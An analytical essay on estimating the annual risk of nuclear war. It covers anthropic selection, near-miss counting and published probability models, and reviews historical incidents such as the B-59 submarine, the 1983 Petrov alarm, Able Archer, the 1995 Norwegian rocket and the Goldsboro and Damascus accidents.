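Intermediate cases also include disasters much smaller than a war. One commenter on *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* considered the American bomber that crashed in North Carolina in 1961 with two nuclear bombs on board. If the bombs had exploded, officials might have recognised an accident, since nobody would expect the Soviet Union to attack farmland with two bombs. Worlds where this happened without a war would have almost as many people as ours. So if such crashes usually caused explosions, we should expect our history to include one, but it doesn't. The essay's author called this a promising counterargument but doubted that the United States would have understood that it had bombed itself. The essay's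 explanation therefore depends on an accidental explosion usually leading to a war that kills nearly everyone.

Some people have tried to strengthen the reply about population by counting fewer of the survivors. Another commenter on the essay argued that only people who think about anthropic questions should count, and that a war would destroy the cities where universities are. A war that halved the population might then cut the number of such thinkers to a tenth, and the odds favoring low risk would fall from 1.49 to 1.10. The essay's author disagreed, saying that any type of observer can be relevant. The proposal also narrows the reference class again, and almost any disaster can look hidden if the class is narrow enough.

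In the discussion of Buck's post, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a war would not have to kill many people to be missing from most people's pasts. If most people with experiences like ours live in computer simulations, and whoever runs them has little interest in ruined civilizations, then few simulated people would find a war in their past. He was unsure of the idea but considered what it would mean for policy. He reasoned that the choices of people outside simulations matter most, and that most such people who see a peaceful record live in worlds where nuclear war is rare. He tentatively concluded that people should act as though nuclear war is rare.

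The absence of medium-sized disasters is weakest as evidence about dangers that can't cause them. Shah accepted that selection would matter much more if most risks were all-or-nothing. The clearest case is a vacuum transition, which has no smaller version that could appear in the historical record. Nuclear war is different because commanders can fire one weapon or thousands, and if they had often fired a few, those uses would be in the record.

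## Can near misses correct the record?

A near miss is an event that could have led to a catastrophe but did not. No limited nuclear war has happened since 1945, but many crises and false alarms might have started one. Nearly everyone survives a near miss, so the people a war would have killed are still alive to count it.

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss to explain what near misses add. Tails means peace, and the coin has landed tails every year since 1955, when he starts his count. We can't tell from the results alone how heavily the coin is weighted towards tails. If it sometimes teetered on its edge before landing tails, as Hellman thinks it did in 1962, the weighting is probably weaker than the results suggest.

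Hellman uses the supersonic airliner Concorde to show how the same reasoning might have saved lives. Until July 2000 Concorde had never had a fatal accident, though it had made far fewer flights than other airliners. Then a tyre hit debris on the runway and burst, rupturing a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire, and the aircraft crashed. The first steps in this sequence had already happened many times. Concorde's tyres had failed between ten and a hundred times as often as those of subsonic airliners, and more than a tenth of Concorde's tyre failures had punctured a fuel tank. Hellman thinks a formal risk analysis might well have grounded the fleet before anyone died. But he chose the example after the crash, and aircraft that had alarming histories but never crashed are rarely used as examples.

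### What a count can measure

The reasoning has a simple form:

annual risk = near misses per year × escalation probability

The escalation probability, *E*, is the chance that a given near miss would have become the catastrophe. If there have been ten nuclear near misses in 81 years, they have happened roughly once every eight years. If *E* is one in ten, the annual risk of nuclear war is about 1.2%.

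Selection distorts the count of near misses only slightly. Suppose dangerous events arise at random and a share *E* of them escalate to war. People in worlds without a war find only the events that did not escalate, so the rate they observe is 1 − *E* times the true rate. If *E* is 25%, the true rate is a third higher than the observed rate, a small error compared with the factor of 5.5 in the volcano example. If Thomas is right that such effects cancel out, no correction is needed.

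The record is much less informative about *E*. Ten near misses without a war show only that *E* is probably not very high. By the 5% standard used earlier for annual risks, they are compatible with any value up to 26%. With a flat prior, Laplace's rule puts the average of *E* after ten peaceful outcomes at 1/12, or about 8%, and there is a 90% chance that *E* lies between 0.5% and 24%.

Counting more near misses improves the estimate of annual risk only a little. The table applies the same flat prior to different counts over the same 81 years.

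| Near misses, none of which escalated | Near misses per year | Average value of *E* | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 | 33% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| 60 | 0.74 | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

Each additional near miss raises the estimated rate of near misses, but its peaceful ending lowers the estimate of *E* by almost the same proportion. The estimated annual risk settles at about 1.2%, the figure that Laplace's rule gave from the 81 years alone. Someone whose only evidence about *E* is the absence of war therefore learns almost nothing about the annual risk from a long list of near misses.

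The list of near misses becomes useful when there is other evidence about *E*. If engineers have good reason to put *E* at 10%, twenty near misses imply twice the annual risk that ten do, 2.5% instead of 1.2%. Before the *Challenger* accident, for example, NASA's managers could have examined the joint to find out how much more erosion it could take, instead of relying on the safe flights.

### Ten crises at 25 percent

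In December 2021 Julia Galef, host of the podcast *Rationally Speaking*, described a puzzle to the philosopher Toby Ord, one of the researchers who used the age of our species to estimate an upper limit on natural extinction rates. She would have given many of the nuclear near misses about a 25% chance of ending in war, but together those chances made it "look really surprising" that no war had happened, so she doubted her ability to judge the individual cases. Ord agreed that such large totals suggest the method is going wrong. He added that very little had been written about how to assign probabilities to past events whose outcomes we know.

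Galef didn't say how many near misses there were. If there were ten, each with an independent 25% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war every time was 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%. Either the world was lucky or the 25% figure is wrong.

The chance of peace after ten near misses would be 78% if each had a 2.5% chance of ending in war, nearly 14 times as high as if each had a 25% chance. By Bayesian updating, someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should now give 25% a probability of about 7%. Someone with strong reasons for 25%, who began by thinking it ten times as likely as 2.5%, should still give it about 42%. Even at 25%, ten near misses would all end peacefully about one time in eighteen, which is unusual but not absurd, so the peaceful outcome can't outweigh good evidence about what happened in each crisis.

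A believer in the anthropic shadow might say that the people who can look back mostly live in worlds that got lucky. As with the four coin flips in *Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, this explains the luck only if almost any war would have killed nearly everyone.

The 5.6% is also correct only if the ten crises were independent trials, and they may not have been. The same leaders, procedures and fear of retaliation may have held back both sides several times in a row. If the ten crises in effect amounted to three independent trials, the chance of peace at 25% each was 42%, so the peaceful outcome would not be surprising. It would also be weaker evidence about *E*. Starting from a flat prior, three peaceful trials leave the average of *E* at 1/5 instead of 1/12, so a leader entering the next crisis should be more worried than if all ten had been independent. The annual risk changes less, falling from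 1.0% with ten trials in 81 years to 0.7% with three.

Crises also differ in severity. If one had a one-in-three chance of ending in war and the other nine had a 1% chance each, the chance of getting through all ten without war was 61%. This difference in severity is the simplest answer to Galef's puzzle, because someone who remembers ten frightening crises may be giving them all the odds of the worst one.

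People might also have learned from each crisis, which would make the later ones safer. Peter Scoblic, who researches nuclear forecasting at New America, a think tank, doubts that this has happened reliably. Historians are still finding new details about the Cuban missile crisis. In the 1983 Able Archer scare, Soviet leaders feared that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack, and the US government didn't declassify important documents about it until 2021. He adds that what scholars have learned matters less than what the American and Russian presidents have learned, since only they can order a launch.

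### How analysts have modelled nuclear war

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) found only nine studies since 1945 that modelled or quantified that probability. Four attempts to use crises or near misses show how much depends on *E*.

Hellman published his first model in 2008 and later explained it to his Stanford students in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*. He considered only wars that might grow out of a crisis over Cuba, and divided the path to war into four steps. He found three events between 1960 and 2010 that could have set off such a crisis: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, Ronald Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and the American plan for missile defences in eastern Europe. That is a rate of 6% a year. One of the three led to a major crisis, so he put the chance of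 that step at one in three, which means the chance of a Cuban crisis is about 2% a year.

The remaining steps had never happened, so Hellman had to estimate their probabilities. He gave a 10 to 50% chance that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and another 10 to 50% that this would grow into full-scale war. The resulting risk is between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. He called it a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war might start. Even so, he compared it to the risk of having between 200 and 5,000 nuclear power plants built around one's home.

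Hellman's lower limit of 10% excludes McGeorge Bundy's estimate of about 1%, which Hellman set aside because Kennedy's advisers hadn't known about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes at sea or the battlefield nuclear weapons in Cuba. This is a good reason to distrust Bundy's figure, but it doesn't tell us what the right figure is. In his later chapter, Hellman gives the interval he used in 2008 as 1 to 50%. Using 1% as the lower limit would reduce the low end of the result from 0.02% to 0.002% a year.

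Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied a different danger, that American or Russian leaders might launch missiles because they wrongly believed they were under attack. Their June 2013 preprint includes a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could lead to such a launch. In the American procedure, a signal from one kind of sensor prompts a Missile Display Conference, where officers investigate it. If another kind of sensor seems to confirm the signal, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they then have high confidence in the threat, they call a Missile Attack Conference to brief the president, who must decide whether to launch before the missiles arrive. If a submarine has fired from near the coast, the president can have almost no time to decide.

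The model needs a rate of false alarms and the chance that each stage leads to the next. Barrett and his co-authors took the rates from American figures for 1977 to 1983 and assumed that the Soviet and Russian system worked in roughly the same way. They also needed the chances that officers would pass an alarm up to the president and that the president would then launch. These steps had rarely or never ended badly, so they used the method shown above, a flat prior updated on the absence of disaster. They knew of only one occasion when a leader had explicitly considered launching because of a false alarm, in Russia in 1995. A flat prior updated on that one peaceful case gives an average chance of one in three that the next will end in a launch, and this figure comes almost entirely from the prior.

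In 10,000 runs of the model, with inputs drawn from across their uncertainty, the median annual risk was 0.9% if leaders might believe a false alarm at any time, and 90% of results fell between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would believe one only during a crisis, the median was 0.3%, and 90% of results fell between 0.001% and 5%. The averages were higher, at 2% and 1%, because a few runs produced very large risks. The average is the right figure for how likely a war is next year, since it accounts for the chance of those very dangerous cases.

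Barrett and colleagues also found that halving the number of false alarms would not halve the estimated risk. Fewer alarms on record provide less evidence that officers reliably stop them, so the model's estimate of the chance that one reaches the president goes up. The same cancellation appears in the table of counts above. It reflects what an analyst can infer from the record, though fewer alarms would presumably make an actual mistaken launch less likely.

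The model is more useful for comparing safety measures, because many of its doubtful inputs are the same on both sides of the comparison. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to recognise a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%. If only one did, the risk would fall to 0.5%. These comparisons still depend on the assumed decision times, but not on knowing whether the true annual risk is 0.1% or 5%.

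Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds*, asked how much danger the world had already passed through. For the Cuban missile crisis, he gave Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates equal weight, which put the chance of war at 21.3% before accounting for the outcome. Updating on the crisis's peaceful end lowered this to 11.5%. The figure fell so far because he gave the two men's combined opinion about as much weight as a single observed crisis. If he had instead assumed that either Kennedy or Bundy was right, but not both, the same outcome would have lowered the figure only to 16%.

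He then estimated the danger from accidents and false alarms. He started with a list of twenty mishaps, mostly American, compiled by Alan Phillips, a radiologist and campaigner against nuclear weapons, and assumed that the more secretive Soviet side had a similar number. He weighted each mishap by how easily someone might have mistaken it for an attack, with a false missile warning counting five times as much as a mishap during a crisis. The weights added up to 100 units of risk. By his reading, only one mishap had been mistaken for an attack, the 1983 alarm in which the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported the signals as false. He also guessed how likely war would have been after each such mistake, from 10% for an accident in calm times to about 76% for the most dangerous false alarms.

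Lundgren put the chance of war from such mishaps during the Cold War at 34.9%. Together with the risk from deliberate escalation in crises, this gave a 44.3% chance of nuclear war over 44 years, or about 1.3% a year. Without the Petrov incident, the risk from mishaps falls by more than half, to 14.6%. Whether to count that incident as a mistake is a judgement. Lundgren did so because the command had installed unreliable technology and Petrov had no technical grounds for overriding it, but one could also say that the system worked, since Petrov correctly called the alarm false.

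Baum and his co-authors described 14 ways in which a nuclear war might begin and collected 60 historical incidents that might have led to one, but declined to give a probability. Estimating it would require knowing how close each incident came to war, and specialists disagree about whether any incident since 1945 came close. Baum and his co-authors suggested thinking of each state as having an inclination to use nuclear weapons and a threshold that this inclination must cross. A near miss is then a moment when the inclination came close to the threshold. Nobody can observe either one, and both vary between leaders and over time.

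More recent estimates have the same structure. In his later chapter, Hellman replaced the four steps with a rougher argument. He thinks an annual risk of 10% is too high because deterrence has lasted 66 years, and 0.1% is too low because it implies that deterrence would last about a thousand years under current policies. There has been one major crisis in 66 years, so a thousand years would bring about fifteen, and he thinks at least one would probably end in war. He settles on 1%, with a range from a third of a percent to 3%.

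The argument against an annual risk as low as 0.1% assumes that *E*, the chance that a major crisis leads to war, is fairly high. With one major crisis every 66 years, an annual risk of 0.1% requires an *E* of 6.6%. If Bundy's 1% is right, the annual risk is only 0.015%, and fifteen crises would have a 14% chance of causing a war. Hellman rejects Bundy's figure on evidence from the Cuban missile crisis itself, so his lower limit depends on that evidence.

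Hellman (2022) wrote in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the world had been playing nuclear Russian roulette about once every fifteen years, and that the war in Ukraine had raised this to once a year. With a six-chambered revolver, that raises the annual risk from about 1% to 17%. Even at the higher rate, there would be a 58% chance of three further years without nuclear use, so those years would barely test the higher estimate.

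Scoblic made his estimate in response to the forecasters who had assessed the danger to Londoners in March 2022. He thought conventional fighting between Russia and NATO would almost certainly come before any nuclear exchange, so he estimated the two steps separately. He put the chance of such fighting within a year at 5% and the chance that it would turn nuclear at 25%, for a combined 1.25%. For the first estimate, he could draw on many occasions when the two sides had come close to a clash and avoided it. For the second, he had only his own judgement and an informal survey of experts, whose answers varied widely.

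### Why the answers differ so much

| Estimate | What it covers | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University handout on the 2008 model | Full-scale war from a Cuban crisis | 0.02–0.5% |
| Hellman, later chapter | Any major nuclear war | About 1%, range 0.33–3% |
| Barrett and colleagues, false alarms at any time | Mistaken launch by the US or Russia | Median 0.9%, 90% range 0.02–7% |
| Barrett and colleagues, false alarms in crises only | Mistaken launch by the US or Russia | Median 0.3%, 90% range 0.001–5% |
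| Lundgren | War from crises and mishaps in the Cold War | 1.3% |
| Scoblic | Nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO after March 2022 | 1.25% |

The estimates disagree partly because they cover different events. A war over Cuba and a launch caused by a false alarm are two of many routes to nuclear war, so estimates of their likelihood can differ tenfold without contradicting each other. Simon Beard, who studies human extinction, compared several such estimates, including a survey on wars that could cause extinction, and concluded that the chance of nuclear war is around 0.1% a year and might be considerably higher. Averaging figures for different events cannot support that conclusion, because the total risk of nuclear war must be at least as large as the risk from any one route.

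The analysts also disagree about what to count. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* describes many points in the Cuban missile crisis where incomplete information, subordinates' actions or mistakes could have led to escalation. Hellman counts the whole episode as one major crisis, while Lundgren assumes ten mishaps on each side within it. Either is reasonable if the analyst uses an *E* that matches the unit counted. Multiplying the number of small incidents by the odds Kennedy gave for the whole crisis would count the same danger many times.

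The widest gaps come from *E*, and multiplying several uncertain steps makes them wider. Hellman estimates two steps by judgment, each with a range of a factor of five, so their product ranges over a factor of 25. Breaking a problem into parts helps when some of the parts can be measured, but when none can, it spreads the guesswork over more steps and may make the result look more rigorous than it is.

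Hellman has proposed ways to learn about *E* without waiting for a war. Historians could study how often deterrence failed before nuclear weapons, as in 1914, and governments could release the results of war games in which nuclear use escalated. Both would provide some evidence, though nobody in 1914 expected to lose their capital within an hour, and players in a war game know that their own families are safe. His estimates for single incidents rest on little data. He estimates a chance of about 25% that a Soviet submarine would have fired its nuclear torpedo in 1962, partly because one of two officers reportedly wanted to. He estimates a 50% chance that a British general would have obeyed an order that risked fighting Russian troops in Kosovo in 1999, since one of the two generals involved favoured it.

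### Where the method works

Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has routinely analysed near misses at nuclear power plants through its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. For each failure or other abnormal event, its analysts take what happened as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to damage to the reactor core. They call an event a precursor if this chance was at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it was at least one in a thousand. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Commission estimated that the damage had added about six in a thousand to the chance of a core accident.

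An *E* of six in a thousand depends on modelling as much as Hellman's 10 to 50% does, but its inputs are better. Reactor operators test pumps, valves and emergency generators regularly, so engineers know how often each one fails. Suppose a plant loses its outside electricity and depends on two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both generators fail once in 10,000 attempts. If one failure in ten has a cause that would disable both, such as contaminated fuel, both fail about once in 1,000 attempts. Engineers can estimate how common such shared causes are. They can't do the same for two presidents, because each has rarely or never faced a real nuclear decision.

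The Commission also looks at each event separately, rather than assuming that a fixed share of all events would have become accidents. In workplace safety, that assumption is known as Heinrich's triangle. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, claimed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Many managers concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing small accidents, and that fewer small accidents meant a lower risk of large ones.

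Critics have found serious problems with both the ratio and its use. Nobody has been able to produce Heinrich's original case files. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked in insurance, studied about 1.75 million accident reports and found a different ratio of one serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 incidents with no loss. A single ratio also combines very different hazards. Lifting boxes causes many sprained backs and almost no deaths, while high-voltage work causes few injuries, but a large share of them are fatal. A company that prevented all its sprains would have a much better injury record but the same risk of electrocution.

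In the near-miss model, a fixed ratio means using the same value of *E* for every incident. Nuclear incidents vary at least as much as injuries do. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* describes a 1960 incident in which an early-warning system reported incoming missiles when the moon was rising. Baum's 60 incidents also include the Cuban missile crisis and a false alarm caused by a bear.

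The American alarm figures from 1977 to 1983 show how much such an assumption matters. Over those seven years, officers held 999 Missile Display Conferences and six Threat Assessment Conferences, but no Missile Attack Conference, the level at which the decision would have gone to the president. If alarms moved from the second level to the third as rarely as from the first to the second, about one time in 167, an alarm would reach the president roughly once in 190 years. If we instead start from a flat prior and update on the six alarms that officers stopped, the next one has a one in eight chance of reaching the president, which implies about one every nine years. The two estimates use the same counts but differ by a factor of about twenty. A better estimate would have to come from what the officers did in those six cases and how close they came to escalating the alarm.

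## How close did the nuclear near misses come to war?

How likely an incident was to end in war depends on what had already gone wrong and what else would have had to go wrong. Historians can investigate both, though for some of the most famous cases they have only a few witnesses, who disagree. In four of the six cases below, someone might have fired a nuclear weapon because of a mistake, and in the other two, a weapon might have exploded by accident.

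### The submarine B-59

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left their Arctic base for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American warships tracked one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. With its batteries exhausted, B-59 surfaced that night. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff.

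The National Security Archive (2022), which collects declassified documents, published Arkhipov's only known public account, given at a Moscow conference in 1997. He described planes passing 20 to 30 metres above the tower, searchlights, and more than 300 shells from automatic cannon. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky thought war had begun and called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo to be prepared. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called him back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

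Nobody who reported this order had been on the conning tower. Arkhipov had been there, but he said only that a captain in that position might have dived on instinct and then believed he was at war. He left out his own part and was unhappy that the story had come out. Vadim Orlov, who led the radio interception team on B-59, gave a different account, which the National Security Archive also holds in translation. He recalled that Savitsky flew into a rage while the submarine was still under water, then consulted Arkhipov and a political officer and decided to surface.

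These accounts may describe two separate moments or one that people remembered differently. Either way, Savitsky would still have had to repeat or confirm the order, and the crew would have had to prepare and fire the torpedo. American and Soviet leaders would then have had to respond to a nuclear explosion at sea.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, followed by four more. The system gave the warning its highest reliability rating. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields had lined up in a way that maximised the sunlight reflected from high clouds.

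Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later said he had thought there was an even chance that it was real. According to case studies by Chatham House, a British research institute, he doubted that the United States would start a war with so few missiles, and no radar or telescope had confirmed them. He was an engineer who had spent weeks fixing faults in the main computer, and he was on duty that night only because a colleague was ill.

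The main dispute is about what would have happened if Petrov had reported a real attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) describes the word "LAUNCH" on the screen as an automatic order to prepare for retaliation. Specialists' accounts suggest the alarm was less decisive. The satellite centre may have passed it up the chain of command automatically, whatever Petrov said, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it before political leaders did.

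Podvig (1994), a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, explained that Soviet designers wanted every warning to come from both satellites and ground radars, which work on different physical principles. The Soviet Union never completed its radar network, so the satellites mattered more than the designers had intended. Chatham House thinks that Soviet forces probably planned to retaliate only once they were under attack, not on a warning. If so, a false report from Petrov's post would have frightened his superiors, but Soviet forces would not have fired back until American missiles arrived.

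### Able Archer

Six weeks later, NATO staff rehearsed releasing nuclear weapons in an imaginary war in Europe. The exercise, Able Archer, took place every year, but in 1983 it used new message formats and followed a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American troops. Soviet intelligence officers were already looking for signs of a surprise attack, and they saw some of the signs on their list. Documents released in 2021 indicate that the commander of Soviet air forces in Poland ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. According to Slate's *Apocalypse Averted* (2021), this included loading nuclear bombs onto aircraft.

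Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, an American intelligence officer in Europe, noticed the Soviet alert and advised his commander not to raise an alert in response. Chatham House notes that standard procedure would have been to tell their superiors, who might have decided otherwise. Perroots later wrote that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known the full scale of the alert.

Historians disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. A 1990 review for the US president's intelligence advisers concluded that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". But the available records of the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main committee, don't mention the exercise, and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior commander at the time, later couldn't remember it. Some records are still secret. The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was in hospital,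 and conversations there may not have been recorded.

There is much better evidence that parts of the Soviet armed forces really went on alert than that Moscow planned to strike first. War would therefore most plausibly have begun with an accident or an American counter-alert while Soviet aircraft were carrying nuclear bombs.

### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch a month earlier, but the message never reached the radar operators. The rocket looked on their screens like a missile from an American submarine. Russian officers also knew that an enemy might begin an attack with a single high-altitude explosion to blind their radars. President Boris Yeltsin soon announced that he had, for the first time, used the "nuclear briefcase" that connected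 him to his commanders.

Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares Western and Russian accounts, which disagree about nearly everything that happened after the alarm. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert reached the briefcase but reportedly not the missile crews. Podvig doubts that it reached Yeltsin that day, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rates the danger at three out of ten, because the Russian system is not designed to respond to a single missile and its standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

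This disagreement matters for Barrett and his colleagues' false-alarm model, because the rocket was their only example of a leader explicitly considering a launch. Without it, their estimated chance that the next such case would end in a launch rises from one in three to one in two. A sceptical account of an incident can therefore raise the calculated risk, because it removes one of the few cases in which a leader decided not to launch.

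### Goldsboro and Damascus

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell to the ground. One bomb's parachute opened, and the bomb went through most of the steps that would arm it in a real attack. A safety switch, which the crew had left at "safe", prevented the rest. The other bomb hit the ground at high speed and broke apart. In 1969 Parker Jones, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, reviewed the accident and concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit could plausibly have armed the bomb as the aircraft broke up.

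On 18 September 1980 a maintenance worker at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket, which fell down the shaft and pierced a fuel tank. The missile exploded early the next morning, killing one airman. The blast threw the warhead out of the silo, but the warhead did not detonate or leak.

| Case | What stopped it | What else stood in the way |
|---|---|---|
| B-59 | Officers calmed Savitsky | The crew still had to prepare and fire the torpedo, and leaders still had to escalate |
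| September 1983 alarm | Petrov reported a false alarm | Higher command centres, later radar evidence, a decision by political leaders, and probably a policy of waiting for an attack |
| Able Archer | American forces did not raise their own alert, and the exercise ended | No known order from Moscow to attack, and local commanders would have needed one or acted without it |
| Norwegian rocket | Operators saw that it was not heading for Russia | The rocket was alone, and launch crews apparently received no alert |
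| Goldsboro | One switch stayed at "safe" | In Jones's view, nothing reliable |
| Damascus | The warhead never received the signals that arm it in flight | Its ordinary explosives, if set off by accident, would probably have scattered radioactive material without a nuclear explosion |

The Goldsboro accident came closest to a nuclear explosion, but probably not to war. A hydrogen bomb exploding in North Carolina would have been a disaster, but it would have led to war only if the president had mistaken it for a Soviet attack. The B-59 incident had more steps left before an explosion, but it happened at sea during the worst crisis of the Cold War, when both sides expected to fight.

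### Two readings of the same record

In *“On the brink”—really?*, Tertrais (2017), a French specialist in nuclear strategy, examined dozens of alleged crises and technical incidents since 1945. He ranked them from "not-so-close" to "very distant" and concluded that the people in charge of nuclear weapons have been responsible and careful, with rare exceptions. Some historians share much of this view. Gavin (2020) wrote in *How Dangerous?* that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis. Stigler (2016), in *The Danger of False Peril*, questioned how serious even that threat was.

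The political scientist Scott Sagan reached a darker conclusion in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), after searching the archives of the American nuclear forces. He tested two theories of how organisations handle hazards. One is that backup systems, training and a strong commitment to safety can make them very reliable. The other is that failures in complex systems interact in ways nobody foresees, so accidents are bound to happen eventually. He had expected the evidence to support the more hopeful theory, but he found many incidents that fitted the pessimistic one.

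In one of Sagan's examples, from the same day as the B-59 incident, an American U-2 spy plane strayed over Soviet territory near Alaska. Soviet fighters chased it, and American F-102 fighters took off to protect it. The crisis alert was meant to make the United States safer, but it had replaced the F-102s' ordinary missiles with nuclear ones, which each pilot could physically fire on his own. Sagan wrote that the only remaining control over the weapons was the pilots' discipline.

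*Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House report by Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), describes 13 cases from 1962 to 2002. They concluded that inadvertent nuclear use was more likely than widely believed, and that individuals had several times "saved the day" by disobeying protocol. They left out weapon accidents such as Goldsboro because their subject was misjudgement, not faulty equipment.

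Much of the disagreement is about whether the remaining safeguards would have worked. Tertrais and Podvig can point to several more steps between Petrov and a launch, but Sagan argues that these steps are not independent. For example, if three safeguards each fail independently about one time in ten, all three fail together about once in 1,000 incidents. But suppose that in one incident out of ten, everyone already expects an attack and each safeguard fails half the time, while in the other nine each fails one time in twenty. Each safeguard still fails about one time in ten on average, but all three now fail together about once in 80 incidents.

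Nobody knows how likely each incident was to lead to war, but the historical context can show which were more dangerous. Petrov's alarm in 1983 came weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, when Soviet leaders feared a first strike, so his superiors may have been more willing to believe it than they would have been in 1975. The Norwegian rocket flew in 1995, when relations between Russia and the West were friendly, so it was more likely that several officers would all doubt the warning. The case that war was not close is much stronger for 1995 than for 1962 or 1983.

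### Luck or skill?

In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, Pelopidas (2017) argues that scholars and officials are too confident that leaders can manage nuclear crises. He examines interpretations of the Cuban missile crisis and challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into caution. Richard Ned Lebow, who has written with him on the crisis, had already called nuclear crisis management "a dangerous illusion" in the subtitle of a 1987 book. Both think luck helped decide the outcome in 1962. If they are right, a peaceful record can't be credited entirely to deterrence or competent leaders.

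An outcome owes something to luck when it depended on things that nobody involved had arranged or could control. Historians can look for luck by imagining that one accidental detail was different and asking whether the outcome would probably have been the same. If a different officer had been on Petrov's shift, would he have reported an attack? If the stairway on B-59 had been clear, would Savitsky have reached the torpedo officer before Arkhipov could stop him? Petrov's judgement was skilful, but he was on duty that night by luck, because his organisation had put someone else on the rota. His case is therefore good evidence about him but weaker evidence about the organisation.

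In a few cases, we can compare what happened when one person withheld a warning and another passed it on. In 1962 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a telephone code to warn that a Soviet attack was imminent. The signal came in November, after his arrest. Gervase Cowell, the British officer who received it, guessed that the Soviets had broken the code and told nobody. Penkovsky's American handler received the same signal and passed it on. The handler's superiors checked further, and the main consequence was that the Soviets caught and expelled an American diplomat. The outcome probably didn't depend on Cowell's silence, which writers often cite as a narrow escape, because the American side followed procedure and there was still no war.

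Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command and control, said that false alarms were frequent because the warning technology was unreliable. If Soviet officers correctly dismissed dozens of alarms, Petrov's decision was less exceptional than the story suggests, and experience with false alarms was a safeguard. But officers who grow used to false alarms may also dismiss a real one, so a good record of preventing accidental war can come partly from habits that weaken the warning system.

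It is quite plausible that luck decided one or two of the 13 cases in *Too Close for Comfort*, but very hard to believe that it decided most of them. If all 13 had been coin tosses between peace and nuclear use, the chance of every one ending well would have been 1 in 8,192. If two had been coin tosses and the rest fairly safe, the chance would have been about one in four. This reasoning does not apply to the extreme case discussed earlier, in which almost any nuclear use would have killed nearly everyone.

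### Missing incidents and embellished ones

The list of known incidents is incomplete. The commanders of the four submarines left the B-59 incident out of their report to Moscow, and the public first heard of it in 1995, 33 years later. Bennett counted 13 accidental close calls in addition to his dozen episodes of contemplated use, but he treats the known cases as a lower bound because governments keep records secret. The gap may be larger for weapon accidents. The Pentagon recognises 32 serious ones, but Drollette's *Near-misses, close calls, and early warnings* reports that Eric Schlosser, a journalist who wrote a book on the Damascus accident, thinks the true number is probably in the hundreds.

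The list also covers countries unevenly. None of the 13 cases in *Too Close for Comfort* involves China, France or North Korea, and Lewis and colleagues warn that the lack of known cases in China and North Korea does not mean that none occurred. The United States looks accident-prone partly because it releases more documents than other nuclear states. Officials also choose which records to keep. The historian Vojtech Mastny has pointed out that East German intelligence officers shredded many files in late 1989 but spared those that showed their agents as competent or as peacemakers.

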